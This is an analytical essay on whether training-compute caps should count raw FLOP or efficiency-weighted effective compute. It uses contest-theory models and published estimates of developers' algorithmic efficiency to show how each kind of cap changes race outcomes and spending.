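# Nominal FLOP caps and effective-compute caps when AI developers differ in algorithmic efficiency

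## Training-compute caps and the contest model of a race

A training-compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Its supporters mostly want it to slow a race towards dangerous systems. A law or treaty can set either a nominal cap or an effective-compute cap. A nominal cap limits every developer to the same number of raw arithmetic operations. An effective-compute cap weights each developer's operations by its algorithmic efficiency and applies the same limit to the weighted total. The two caps would be equivalent if all developers were equally efficient. But some have better algorithms than others, so two companies with the same allowance under a nominal cap can train models with quite different capabilities.

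How much this matters depends on how developers respond. A developer that expects to lose may spend less, and so may one that expects an easy win. Economists study such situations with contest theory, which covers lobbying, lawsuits, research races and other cases where several parties spend resources on a prize they cannot all have.

### Training compute, thresholds and caps

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these that go into training a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. (A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed.)

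More training compute has, so far, produced better models. The best evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Researchers have found "scaling laws", fairly smooth curves along which loss falls as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Models' abilities also improve with compute, but less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly do arithmetic, and scores jumped once training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from scoring that gives no partial credit. Developers have acted on the general pattern, increasing the compute behind notable models four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

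A law can attach very different consequences to a number of FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer whose model passes a threshold may continue but takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and monitoring incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also contained a threshold, but President Trump revoked the order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends this modest use of a threshold, as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, on the ground that compute is only a rough indicator of danger.

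A cap, by contrast, forbids training above a set amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists strict limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

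These numbers are hard to interpret without a rule for which operations count. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run, but the EU AI Act includes all compute a developer uses before release to make the model more capable, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Below, x is the total compute counted under the rule.

### Effective compute and the two caps

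Scher and colleagues point out that algorithms and data keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a later year will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same amount today. Because this weakens their own ceiling, their draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. Two developers that use the same amount of compute in the same year can also produce models of different capability, if one has methods that the other lacks.

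The efficiency multiplier, a, puts a number on the difference. It is how many operations a reference method would need to match what one operation achieves with a developer's own methods. A developer with a = 2 gets as much from one operation as the reference method gets from two. (How anyone would measure this is a separate problem, and not an easy one.) The definitions then take a line each:

- Effective compute: e = a × x
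- Nominal cap: x ≤ X for every developer, which allows effective compute of up to a × X
- Effective cap: a × x ≤ E for every developer, which allows raw operations of up to E / a

The efficiency ratio, k, is the more efficient developer's multiplier divided by the less efficient developer's.

If two developers have multipliers of 2 and 1, so that k = 2, then under a nominal cap of 10 units of operations the efficient developer can reach 20 units of effective compute and its rival can reach 10. Equal operations therefore still leave a twofold gap in effective compute. Under an effective cap of 10, both can reach 10 units of effective compute, which limits the efficient developer to 5 units of operations.

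The multiplier a depends on how few operations a developer needs to reach a given performance, not on chip prices. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use "compute efficiency" to cover both this and the number of operations a dollar buys. In a race without a cap, the distinction hardly matters, because a developer that pays half as much per operation and one that needs half as many operations both get effective compute at half the cost. Under a nominal cap it matters a good deal, because cheaper chips don't let a developer use more operations than the cap allows.

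### The race as a contest

Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest by its contestants, what each can spend, the prize, the cost of spending, and a rule that turns everyone's spending into chances of winning. Economists call that rule the contest success function. A contestant's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spends. Economists usually predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contestant would gain by changing only its own choice.

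*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the pursuit of human-level AI as a winner-takes-all contest in which every team has to invest and the losers never get their investment back. Training compute fits this model because a company that finishes second has still paid for its chips and electricity.

In the example, the prize is worth 100 to each of the two developers, and a unit of operations costs each of them 1, in arbitrary units. The example also needs a rule for deciding who wins, and there are two standard choices.

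### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and every bidder pays its bid. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale apply this model to lobbyists competing for a political favour, and they consider it suitable for research and development contests too. Here a bid is an amount of effective compute, and the developer with more of it wins the whole prize of 100.

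No pair of fixed bids can be an equilibrium. If the less efficient developer bids 40 units, its rival would bid slightly more, at a cost of about 20, and win. The less efficient developer would then have wasted 40, so it would do better either to top the new bid or to stay out. But if it stays out, the efficient developer has no reason to train with more than a tiny amount of compute, and the less efficient developer would then do better to bid again. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, therefore look for an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each bidder draws its bid at random, with probabilities its opponent cannot exploit.

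The contest is easier to analyze in effective units. Baye and colleagues observe that a bidder with lower costs behaves exactly like a bidder who values the prize more highly. An effective unit costs the efficient developer one half and its rival 1, so the prize is worth 200 effective units to the efficient developer and 100 to its rival. A developer's reach is the highest effective compute that it is willing to use and the rules permit. With no cap, only willingness limits reach, so the developers' reaches are also 200 and 100.

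The less efficient developer will never go above 100, since at that point it has spent the entire prize. The efficient developer therefore never needs to go above 100 either, and 100 effective units cost it only 50. It can count on a profit of about 50 by bidding just over its rival's limit, and 50 is also what it gets in equilibrium. The strategies are these:

- The efficient developer picks its effective compute at random between 0 and 100, every amount being equally likely.
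- The less efficient developer stays out half the time. The other half, it picks at random from the same range in the same way.

Neither developer can gain by favouring one bid over another. If the less efficient developer bids e, it wins with probability e/100 and pays e, so its expected payoff is zero for every e. If the more efficient developer bids e, it wins with probability (100 + e)/200 and pays e/2, so its expected payoff is 50 for every e.

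Half the time, the efficient developer faces no opposition and wins. In the other half, both developers draw from the same range and are equally likely to win. The efficient developer's overall chance of winning is therefore 3/4, or 1 − 1/(2k) for any ratio k. Its average effective compute is 50, which costs it 25. The less efficient developer averages 50 when it takes part, which is half the time, so it also spends 25 on average. The expected payoff is 50 for the efficient developer and 0 for the other.

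It is more natural to read the probabilities as what a well-informed rival should expect when each company keeps its plans secret. Two companies are unlikely to choose the size of a training run at random.

The efficiency gap lowers spending. If both developers had a multiplier of 1, each would spend 50 on average, and together they would spend the full value of the prize. With k = 2, the total falls to 50. Che and Gale explain that the weaker bidder holds back because it must pay its bid even if it loses, which lets the stronger bidder bid less too. The effect grows with the gap. At k = 4, the less efficient developer stays out three quarters of the time and the efficient one wins 7 races in 8.

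### The lottery contest

An all-pay auction gives the whole prize to the leading developer, however small its lead. In a lottery contest, more effort raises a developer's chance of winning without making it certain. Each developer's chance equals its share of total effective compute. For the efficient developer, that is 2x₁ / (2x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is its number of raw operations and x₂ is its rival's.

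This contest has an equilibrium in which neither developer randomises. Let p be the efficient developer's chance of winning. If either developer increases its operations by 1 per cent, its own chance rises by about p(1 − p) percentage points. Each spends until the extra chance is worth only what it costs, which happens when its spending equals 100 × p × (1 − p), so both spend the same amount. If they use the same number of raw operations, the efficient developer has twice its rival's effective compute, and p is 2/3. Each then spends 100 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 22.2, and the expected payoffs are 44.4 for the efficient developer and 11.1 for its rival. Corchón derives the same result for any two contestants with equal costs and unequal effectiveness, who make equal efforts while the more effective one wins more often. If the efficiency ratio is k, the efficient developer wins with probability k/(k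 + 1).

| No cap, prize of 100 | All-pay auction, k = 2 | Lottery, k = 2 | All-pay auction, k = 1 | Lottery, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient developer's chance of winning | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average spending by each developer | 25 | 22.2 | 50 | 25 |
| Efficient developer's payoff | 50 | 44.4 | 0 | 25 |
| Less efficient developer's payoff | 0 | 11.1 | 0 | 25 |

(With k = 1 the developers are equally efficient, and the labels in the rows are interchangeable.)

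In both contests, the two developers spend the same amount on average, and so use the same number of raw operations, yet one wins two or three times as often as the other. This matters for the choice between caps because an inspector who counted only FLOP over many such races would conclude that the developers were equals.

Neither rule describes AI exactly. Heim and Pilz point out that where models compete head to head, as in trading or chess, a small edge in performance may bring a disproportionate reward, which favours the auction. But research also involves luck, and customers don't all buy from one company, which favours the lottery. (Corchón notes that the chance of winning can also be read as a share of the prize, so a 2/3 chance could mean two thirds of a market.) Mealem and Nitzan's *Discrimination in Contests* puts both rules into one formula, in which an exponent on effort sets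 how decisive a lead is. An exponent of 1 gives the lottery, and as the exponent grows without limit, the formula approaches the all-pay auction. A conclusion that holds at both ends of that range deserves more trust than one that holds at only one.

### What the model assumes

The developers here compete for one prize, and its value doesn't depend on how the race goes. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams invest more when there is a second prize for a useful but not dominant system. Their model also shows that when teams maximise their chance of winning, subject only to not losing money on average, the strongest team invests so much that the others stay out. The developers here maximise expected profit, which leaves room for a weaker competitor.

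The payoffs are also private, and they leave out accidents. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and ask how far they go before stopping. The firms are identical, so neither has better algorithms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that in a large enough market firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. We can use the contest in the running example to work out who is likely to win and how much the race costs the developers, but it doesn't include harm to anyone else.

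In the model, each developer knows both multipliers. This is a strong assumption because AI companies guard their methods closely. The all-pay results depend on it, since the efficient developer's profit of 50 comes from knowing where its rival will give up. The model also fixes the multipliers, so neither developer can spend money on better algorithms instead of more operations.

Finally, capability has to rise with effective compute. This is enough for the all-pay auction, where only the ranking counts, so sudden jumps in capability do not invalidate the model as long as they always favour the developer with more effective compute. The lottery also requires that doubling a developer's effective compute doubles its weight in the draw. Scaling laws do not establish this, because they relate compute to loss, and how much a lower loss improves the chance of winning depends on markets and tasks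 as well as training.

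## What algorithmic efficiency is and how far developers differ

The multipliers of 2 and 1 in the running example are invented. Researchers estimate real ones by comparing how many operations two methods need to reach the same level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines the more efficient of two models with the same performance as the one that took less compute.

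Comparing the algorithmic efficiency of two methods usually gives several answers, because the result depends on the level of performance, the test and the reference method.

### Why one pair of methods can have several multipliers

Suppose that an old training method and a new one both reach a pretraining loss of 3.6 with 10^20 FLOP. With the old method, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.3. With the new one, it lowers the loss by 0.4. (These numbers are made up, and real loss curves flatten out as they approach a floor, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

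| Target loss | Old method needs | New method needs | Multiplier of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10^20 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 1 |
| 3.0 | 10^22 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.2 |
| 2.4 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10 |

The new method is ten times as efficient as the old one for making a good model, but no more efficient for making a poor one. If the two curves were parallel on a logarithmic scale of compute, the multiplier would be the same at every level, as it is in the running example. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead let the multiplier vary with compute, as a function f(C). The new method needs C / f(C) of compute to match the old method at compute C. For the two curves here, f is 3.2 at 10^22 FLOP and 10 at 10^24.

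A subtler problem is that the measured gap between the same two models depends on which method is the reference. Suppose two developers train under a nominal cap of 10^23 FLOP, one with a new method and one with an old method, and reach losses of 2.4 and 2.7. If the old method is the reference, the first developer has 10 times its rival's effective compute. If the new method is the reference, the ratio is only 5.6, because the new method would need 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to reach 2.7. If the reference is a still older method, which starts from the same point but whose loss falls by only 0.2 with each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio is 32. The reference would cancel out of k if the curves were parallel, but here their slopes differ.

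Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic example using a series of ever larger Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each has a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year if the reference is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Transformers replaced after 2017, but doesn't grow at all if the reference is an ordinary Transformer, because the multiplier is then always 2.

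Measured efficiency also depends on the test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published recipes of successive years. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model, beat that of OpenAI's older GPT-2 in loss on a set of educational web pages. On a collection of ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, it did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, though perhaps only because the benchmark scores are noisy. So the same recipe could get a multiplier above 1 on one test and below 1 on another. Using only loss would not solve this problem, because loss is always measured on a particular text and developers train on different text.

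### Scale dependence

In the invented example, the efficiency ratio k depends on the nominal cap X, and a lower cap leaves the leader with a smaller advantage. With the old method as the reference, a developer with the new method has a multiplier of about 2.2 under a cap of 10^21 FLOP, 4.6 under 10^22 and 10 under 10^23.

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real innovations behave like this. They trained small LSTMs and modern Transformers, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted curves to the best results at each amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the estimated floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it.

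Most innovations did not show this pattern. The team also changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or its way of encoding word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. When the researchers reverted four of the changes made since 2017 and retrained at several sizes, the old-style Transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one. The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

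The steep curves matter most at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, and estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times over an LSTM. The move to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as small as 20 times. They infer that developers with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than those with small budgets.

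That is a long extrapolation. Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs more than ten thousand times larger. The experiments also measure a gap that no longer separates the leading developers, all of whom use Transformers. The value of k today depends on whether the methods that companies now hide from one another also have steeper curves, and I know of no public experiment that could settle this.

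In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains from smaller changes depend on scale. They used nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of GPT-2, at two sizes. They added one method at a time to a baseline model, trained each version for 50,000 steps, and counted how many steps it needed to match the baseline's final loss. If a version never reached that loss, they compared it with the baseline at the version's own best loss. A multiplier below 1 means that the method needed more compute than the baseline to reach the same loss.

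| Method added | Multiplier, about 50 million parameters | Multiplier, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods simplify attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each word to the others. Sanderson and colleagues class these two as compute-dependent and the rest as compute-independent. The results only partly fit those labels. The attention methods no longer hurt performance at the larger model size, but neither beat the baseline. The combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. These results suggest that some advantages shrink with scale, but they can't establish a trend,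 because the two sizes were so close together and the runs were far short of full training.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) shows how the problem affects measurements inside a company. He asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms with a fixed supply of compute. In one example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25, though all his numbers are invented for illustration.

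In another, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the algorithms seem to have become about 3.3 times as efficient. But the company could instead measure the gain by training a smaller model with its 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms could match that model with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that real companies measure progress every few months, during which compute grows little, so the two methods give similar answers.

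The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would cap runs at 10^24. An efficiency multiplier measured on today's largest models could therefore be badly wrong for models trained with a hundredth of the compute. The cap would narrow the leader's advantage if it comes from methods whose gains grow with scale, but widen it if it comes from methods that help small models most.

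### What the multiplier may include

A developer's efficiency depends on its training data as well as its architecture and training recipes. Ho suspects that most of the measured gains come from better data, so he prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress".

Patel and Han tested this with public materials. They took representative model recipes and training datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest raised it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering web pages more carefully. Patel and Han think this filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. If so, a low cap could increase the advantage of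 developers who curate data better.

Some engineering improvements don't belong in the multiplier. FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data during the attention step. It cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320, but the model needed as many steps as before to reach the same loss. Like cheaper chips, FlashAttention saves money but adds no capability once a developer has reached a FLOP cap.

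Post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining, is harder to include in a measure of algorithmic efficiency. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models also use more compute to answer each question. A multiplier based only on training compute includes the whole gain but leaves out this extra compute.

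The most awkward case is reuse of earlier models. In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this and similar techniques can save up to about ten times the training compute. Their evidence varies a lot:

- The best distilled language models in one comparison matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5.
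- A game-playing agent that learned from trained teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- MiniMA, a small language model distilled from Meta's LLaMA2-7B, took 50 times less compute.

Several of Pistillo and Villalobos's other examples compare model sizes rather than training compute, and they acknowledge that the underlying experiments had other purposes. The tenfold figure is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude.

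Whether distillation counts as an efficiency gain depends on which operations are counted. Suppose that training a teacher model takes 10 units of operations and a student model matches it with 1. If we count only the student's operations, the multiplier is 10. If we also count the teacher's, the developer has used 11 units to get what the ordinary method delivers for 10, so the multiplier is about 0.9. The EU AI Act would include the compute spent on generating synthetic data, but the teacher's original training is a separate and much larger use of compute. When a competitor trained the teacher, that compute is never included in the student's total.

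Distillation also has a ceiling that other methods lack, so it helps followers more than leaders. Ho notes that it lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with fewer resources, but doesn't by itself let the developer go beyond what its best teacher can do. Pistillo and Villalobos do report students that surpassed their teachers, mostly in reinforcement learning, where a student can keep learning from its own attempts.

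### How fast efficiency grows

Estimates of yearly growth run from less than twofold to twentyfold, largely because they measure different things.

Controlled experiments give estimates at the low end. When Patel and Han changed the training recipe and data together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. That compounds to about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. They used small models, tested only public methods, and left out synthetic data.

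Studies of existing models find faster growth. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which means efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives two other figures: a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

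Although the estimates agree, they may still be far from the true rate. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for the 2024 study runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Ho also acknowledges that his method wrongly assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The flaw is serious for our purposes because k measures the differences between developers.

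Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic efficiency across all training, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times, though he has little confidence in this estimate.

The highest figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a trend line to them. Using this method in 2025, Scher got a median of 16-fold a year, and gave a considered guess of 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Progress at the frontier is a different quantity, namely how much algorithmic improvements add to the best model that anyone can build with a given amount of compute.

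Catch-up is faster for several reasons. A follower can distil the leader's model or train on its text, while the leader has no better model to learn from. The follower also knows that the goal is reachable and may know roughly how. The selection of models matters too, because the first to reach a level may have used compute wastefully, and later ones make the list only because they used unusually little. In an extreme case given by Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a trend, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. It is much more likely that the two companies differed in efficiency all along.

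Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that improvements shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 11-fold on a mathematics benchmark between the first and last parts of a period from late 2022 to early 2025. The least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score of 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell much further, by 50-fold, and by almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. The best model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, enough to account for the entire improvement in the best model's performance.

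### Gaps between named developers

Mertens and colleagues also provide the most direct public estimates of how far developers differ. They collected scores and training compute for 809 models and fitted a regression that predicts a model's score from its compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. A developer whose models do better than their compute and release period would predict has a positive effect in the regression, and its multiplier is 10^(effect / 0.789). Google's effect is 0.627, so its multiplier is 10^0.79, or 6.2.

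The table converts all their main estimates in this way. The reference is a group of small developers, whose multiplier is 1 by definition.

| Developer | Multiplier | Statistically distinguishable from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | Yes |
| Google | 6.2 | Yes |
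| Meta | 4.8 | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

These estimates can reflect reuse of other models' output as well as a developer's secret algorithms, so they don't reliably rank developers by their algorithms. Microsoft's Phi models, which Ho mentions as an example of what synthetic data can do, learned largely from text that other models had written. The regression counts the small model's compute but not its teachers', so at least part of Microsoft's 60.5 probably comes from this reuse.

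The ranking also changes with scale. Across all 809 models, Meta comes out about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. When Mertens and colleagues reran the regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek came out about seven times as efficient as Meta, and Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek fell from 26-fold to 1.3-fold. The ratios from the smaller sample are imprecise because it includes so few models, but they are a good reason not to apply a value of k from small models to large ones.

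A developer's efficiency multiplier also varies from model to model. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap must reflect models built for different purposes, and some is presumably luck. A developer that could train only one model under a cap would not know in advance how efficient that model would be.

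Mertens and colleagues stress that compute matters more than secret methods at the frontier, where it explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance. But the models they studied were built without a cap, and those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. A nominal cap that bound every leading developer would remove most of that variation. Differences in efficiency, which now look modest beside differences in compute, would then explain much more of the difference in performance.

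### American and Chinese developers

Efficiency is even harder to compare between the United States and China, because most comparisons measure how far Chinese models lag in capability. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Neither figure measures efficiency directly, because a lag can come from worse methods, less compute or both.

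Chinese developers have less compute. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs had between ten and a hundred times as much. Combining this with the lag gives a very rough estimate of relative efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* figure for the largest models, and efficiency grows threefold, then effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a seven-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 5 in effective compute. To be only that far behind with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute, Chinese developers would need to be 2 to 20 times as efficient. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the lag corresponds to a factor of about 10, and they would need to be 1 to 10 times as efficient. Both estimates assume that the labs' training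 runs differ in compute by the same ratio as their total compute, which may well be false.

Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), by Azhar and Petrovic, gives a narrower range, estimating that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much from each unit of compute as scaling laws would predict. The article, which follows a group of Americans who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations, argues that China's compute is two to three years behind. That should have put its models more than two years behind, but they trail by only six to eight months, and the article infers its estimate from the difference. The estimate therefore includes the effects of everything the calculation leaves out, including distillation.

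The extent of distillation is disputed. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told her this was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. The cause of the gap's narrowing matters for a cap because better architecture would keep helping a Chinese developer if American progress stopped, whereas distillation would have no new American models to draw on.

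Comparing two models directly avoids some of these problems. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. This suggests an 11-fold difference. However, chip hours are not a count of operations, and the difference may reflect Meta's inefficiency as much as DeepSeek's skill.

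There are also reasons to expect American labs to be more efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* grants that scarce compute pushes labs to economise and try risky ideas, but points out that labs with plenty of compute have efficiency advantages of their own. Presumably, one is that they can test new methods at full scale. If both sides adopt the same method, the gap between them doesn't change.

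Outsiders don't know k for the leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish the compute behind their main models, so Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside website's estimates. Even if those estimates are right, the standard error on OpenAI's effect gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.2 to 550 for its multiplier. The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, so they include none of the models these companies now sell as their best. OpenAI and Anthropic can each compare their own methods on internal loss curves, but neither can run the other's methods.

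## A cap on effective compute and how it levels a contest

Suppose a regulator could measure both developers' multipliers and set the same ceiling, E, on their effective compute. The less efficient developer could then train a model as capable as the best one its rival is allowed to train, but at twice the cost.

Che and Gale worked out in 1998 what an equal ceiling does to an all-pay auction between two lobbyists, one of whom values a political favour more than the other does. Their result carries over to developers because the prize, measured in effective units, is its value times the developer's multiplier: 200 for the efficient developer and 100 for its rival. Che and Gale's limit on bids is then an effective cap. (A nominal cap would translate into unequal limits on the two bids.)

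### Loose and strict caps in the all-pay auction

A cap on effective compute has no effect if it is above 100, because neither developer would exceed 100 anyway. If the cap is below 100, the outcome depends on whether it is above or below 50, half the less efficient developer's value.

Take E = 80 first, and assume that when both developers train at the cap, each is equally likely to win. The equilibrium strategies are now these:

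- The efficient developer trains at the cap 40 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks its effective compute at random between 0 and 60.
- The less efficient developer stays out half the time and trains at the cap 20 per cent of the time. In the remaining 30 per cent, it picks at random between 0 and 60.

Neither developer ever uses between 60 and 80 units. A developer planning to use 70 would do better to use 80, where it would at least tie with a rival at the cap. At the cap, the less efficient developer pays 80 and wins 80 per cent of the time, so it breaks even, as it does with every smaller run. The efficient developer pays 40 and wins 90 per cent of the time, so its profit is still 50.

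The efficient developer still wins three races in four, and each developer still spends 25 on average, because the cap doesn't change the average size of the efficient developer's largest runs. Without a cap, 40 per cent of its runs use between 60 and 100 units, with an average of 80. With the cap, those runs all use exactly 80, so the cap shrinks the runs above 80 and enlarges those below it by the same amount on average. The same is true for any cap E between 50 and 100, because the runs that move to the cap are those between 2E − 100 and 100, and E is the midpoint of that range.

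A regulator may care more about the most capable model than about average spending. A cap of 80 rules out runs between 80 and 100, but it barely lowers the average effective compute of the larger of the two models, from 58.3 to 57.8.

If E = 40 and both developers train at the cap, each wins half the time. Half the prize is worth 50, and reaching the cap costs the less efficient developer 40, so it will enter even if it is sure that its rival will also train at the cap. The cap prevents the more efficient developer from training a slightly larger run to win outright. Neither developer gains from a smaller run, because it would then lose for certain. Both therefore train at the cap every time.

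This costs the efficient developer 20 and its rival 40. The total is 60, compared with 50 without a cap. The efficient developer's payoff falls from 50 to 30, and its rival's rises from 0 to 10. Che and Gale explain that the weaker bidder is normally passive because the stronger one can outbid it. A strict cap removes that ability, so the weaker bidder competes harder.

The outcome changes abruptly at a cap of 50. With a cap just above 50, the efficient developer nearly always trains at the cap, and its rival does so about half the time. If the cap is just below 50, the rival always trains at the cap too, and the total cost jumps from 50 to 75. At exactly 50, the rival breaks even whether it enters or not, so there are many equilibria. With a cap E below 50, the efficient developer pays E/2 and its rival pays E, so the total cost is 1.5 × E, which is more than 50 if E is between 33.3 and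 50. Total effective compute is 2E, which is more than the 75 units the developers use without a cap if E is between 37.5 and 50.

The wider the efficiency gap, the more a badly chosen cap can raise spending. If the efficiency ratio is k, the two developers together spend 100/k without a cap and E × (1 + 1/k) under a strict cap of E. As the cap approaches 50 from below, it multiplies total spending by (k + 1)/2, which is 1.5 when k = 2 and 2.5 when k = 4. When k = 1, no cap raises spending.

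A cap can increase spending without making the best model more capable. With E = 40, the best model always has 40 units of effective compute, well below the uncapped average of 58.3. The extra spending comes from the less efficient developer trying to draw level. A regulator who wants to hold back the frontier would probably accept that, but one who wants fewer companies at the frontier might not.

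### The lottery contest

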